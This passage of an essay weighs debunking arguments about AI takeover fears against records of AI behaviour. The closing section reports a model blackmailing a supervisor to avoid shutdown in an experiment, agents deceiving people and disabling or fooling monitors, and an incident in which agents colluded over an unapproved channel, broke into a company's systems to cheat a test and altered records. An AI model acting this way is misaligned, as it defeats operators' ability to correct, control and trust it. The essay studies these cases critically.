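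This argument refines the fear without dismissing it, since the directors really would have lost something and the workers might lose any remaining chance of appeal. It can also be tested. If it is right, a more varied group will notice problems that others missed. Wylie gives a precedent from archaeology. The first generations of women to make up more than a fifth of archaeologists introduced questions about sex roles in almost every active area of the subject. Nearly half of the attendees at the first conference on the topic, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism, so a change in who does the research can change the questions even when few of the newcomers hold a new theory.

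But an advantage on one question may not carry over to another. Wylie says that workers in a factory on the Mexican border know intimately how managers get the most out of them, but may lack the information to understand why international investors moved the factory there from West Virginia. Similarly, a warehouse worker may know better than any engineer how scoring software treats people, yet have no special knowledge of whether a language model would resist being switched off. Wylie treats the question of which standpoints help with which problems as open, to be settled by research.

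### People who have been ruled

Standpoint theory can also support the fear. Blanche survives by working out early what powerful people intend and doubting what they say about themselves. Someone with that experience might be quick to distrust a company's promise that a system much cleverer than its users will always serve them.

YouGov found greater concern about extinction among Black and Hispanic Americans, which fits this better than Cave's suggestion that oppressed people might worry less. Nobody asked those respondents for their reasons, and Wylie denies that social position gives anyone automatic authority, so their concern can't prove the danger is real. But it makes it hard for a critic to dismiss the fear on behalf of marginalised people without first asking what they think.

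A person whose family lived under colonial rule might also describe the danger differently. They may care less about whether a machine is more intelligent than humans and more about whether the people it rules can refuse to work, appeal against a decision or leave. These questions apply to an AI takeover as much as to an empire, and they are easier to investigate than whether a machine would resemble an ambitious man.

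### Turning the method on the sceptics

Sceptics have interests and positions too. Technology executives may dismiss the danger because they don't want regulation, and researchers who study discrimination compete for some of the same attention as researchers who study AI takeover. Pinker has written books arguing that life is getting safer, and an unfriendly reader could say that he can't bear to think the trend might end. That would be pure Bulverism, but no worse than many explanations of why Musk is afraid.

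Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to this in their survey of people who doubt the risks. They sort the doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", attribute a lack of urgency to a lack of education, and promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Elsewhere they say they can't comment in good faith on whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. Their survey is more useful where they answer an argument. Sceptics often object that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They quote the reply that companies are already spending huge sums to build more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

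When each side can explain away the other's beliefs, Srinivasan doubts that there is a neutral way to decide between them. She imagines a man who tells her that she is a feminist only because of left-wing indoctrination. She answers that her views come from reflecting on women's experiences. He replies that she can only consider this a good method if she is already a feminist. Neither can describe how she formed her belief without taking a side. A person who fears a takeover may likewise say that an argument about goals and shutdown convinced him, while a critic says his privilege did. Which description people accept depends largely on whether they already think the argument is good.

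Srinivasan adds that debunking can undermine itself, because the belief that a contingent social history makes beliefs unjustified has such a history too. People who have studied in certain university departments are more likely to attribute a fear to privilege. A critic who considers this irrelevant should allow the same defence to people who learned about AI risk on an internet forum.

Commercial interest is no more reliable as a guide. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes tests of the new model, rated the risk from misalignment as "low". A suspicious reader could say that the company wanted to reassure its customers. If the rating had been high, the same reader could have said that the company was advertising the model's power. The company's interest would explain either rating, so it doesn't show which is correct.

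### What the warnings do

A critic can avoid these difficulties by leaving open whether the fear is justified. Srinivasan thinks Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault took this approach when they traced the history of moral and political ideas, asking whom an idea serves and what it lets people do. A recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights helped to legitimize Western intervention in former colonies. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for failing to improve the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is explaining why talk of human rights became so successful, not blaming human rights for anything.

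O'Sullivan's account of how technology companies profit from the warnings is of this kind. It could be true even if superintelligence were extremely dangerous. The appropriate response would then be to have someone other than the companies make the decisions, and people who believed the warnings would have a more urgent reason to want this than people who didn't.

### What AI systems have done

Records of how AI systems behave exist regardless of who fears those systems. The shutdown experiments are one example, though they are harder to interpret than the headlines suggested. Thorstad thinks most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also discusses a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave Claude 4 access to invented emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and was going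 to shut it down at five o'clock. It often tried to use the affair to stop the shutdown.

As with the other shutdown tests, Thorstad questions the step from such behaviour to a catastrophe. The experimenters had presented the model with a threat and a means of blackmail, so its behaviour shows what it could do in such a situation, but not how often that situation would arise.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as resistance. The grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) count words alone as resistance if a model pleads to be kept running, bargains, makes the user feel guilty or asks for a backup. A model can be sentimental about the shutdown without resisting, but even a polite attempt to delay it counts. A reader who concludes from a plea that the machine dreads death is making the mistake that Xenophanes described. But the plea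 could still persuade an operator to leave the system running, whatever was or wasn't behind it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put little weight on staged demonstrations in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It found that AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text, routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits when they faced hard tasks, in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. It also found that the most advanced models did their hardest reasoning in ordinary language, so people can probably monitor them. Real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them.

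A much larger incident followed in July. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises the investigation that followed by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated through a channel nobody had approved. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to alter records along the way.

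This is strong evidence that AI systems can act far outside their authorised scope, in large numbers and against a real company, without anyone telling them to. It also comes close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since the agents treated security measures as obstacles to a good score. But it does not support the older picture of an uprising, because the investigators describe agents trying to pass a test, which does not require a grievance against the people who set it.

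The incident also falls well short of showing that AI could take over, because breaking into a company's computers is easier than keeping control of a society whose members are trying to take it back. Not every agent joined in, either. A comment on the forum copy of the investigators' report quotes a passage about one that refused and called another agent's activity malicious. The commenter wanted to know the refusing agent's name so that people could honour it. Seeing a hero in that agent may be as much a projection as seeing a resentful slave in one that cheats.

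Readers of such a report have to trust the people who wrote it, so their independence matters. According to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the beginning of the report, two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Another comment on the forum criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. That criticism is about who can see the evidence, which is a more useful question about a company than whether its founders fear their workers.

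The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Researchers could give "motives" a testable meaning, though the word can make people imagine a human mind. If they suspect that an agent cheats because its training rewarded high scores regardless of how it got them, they can train another agent without that reward and see whether it still cheats.
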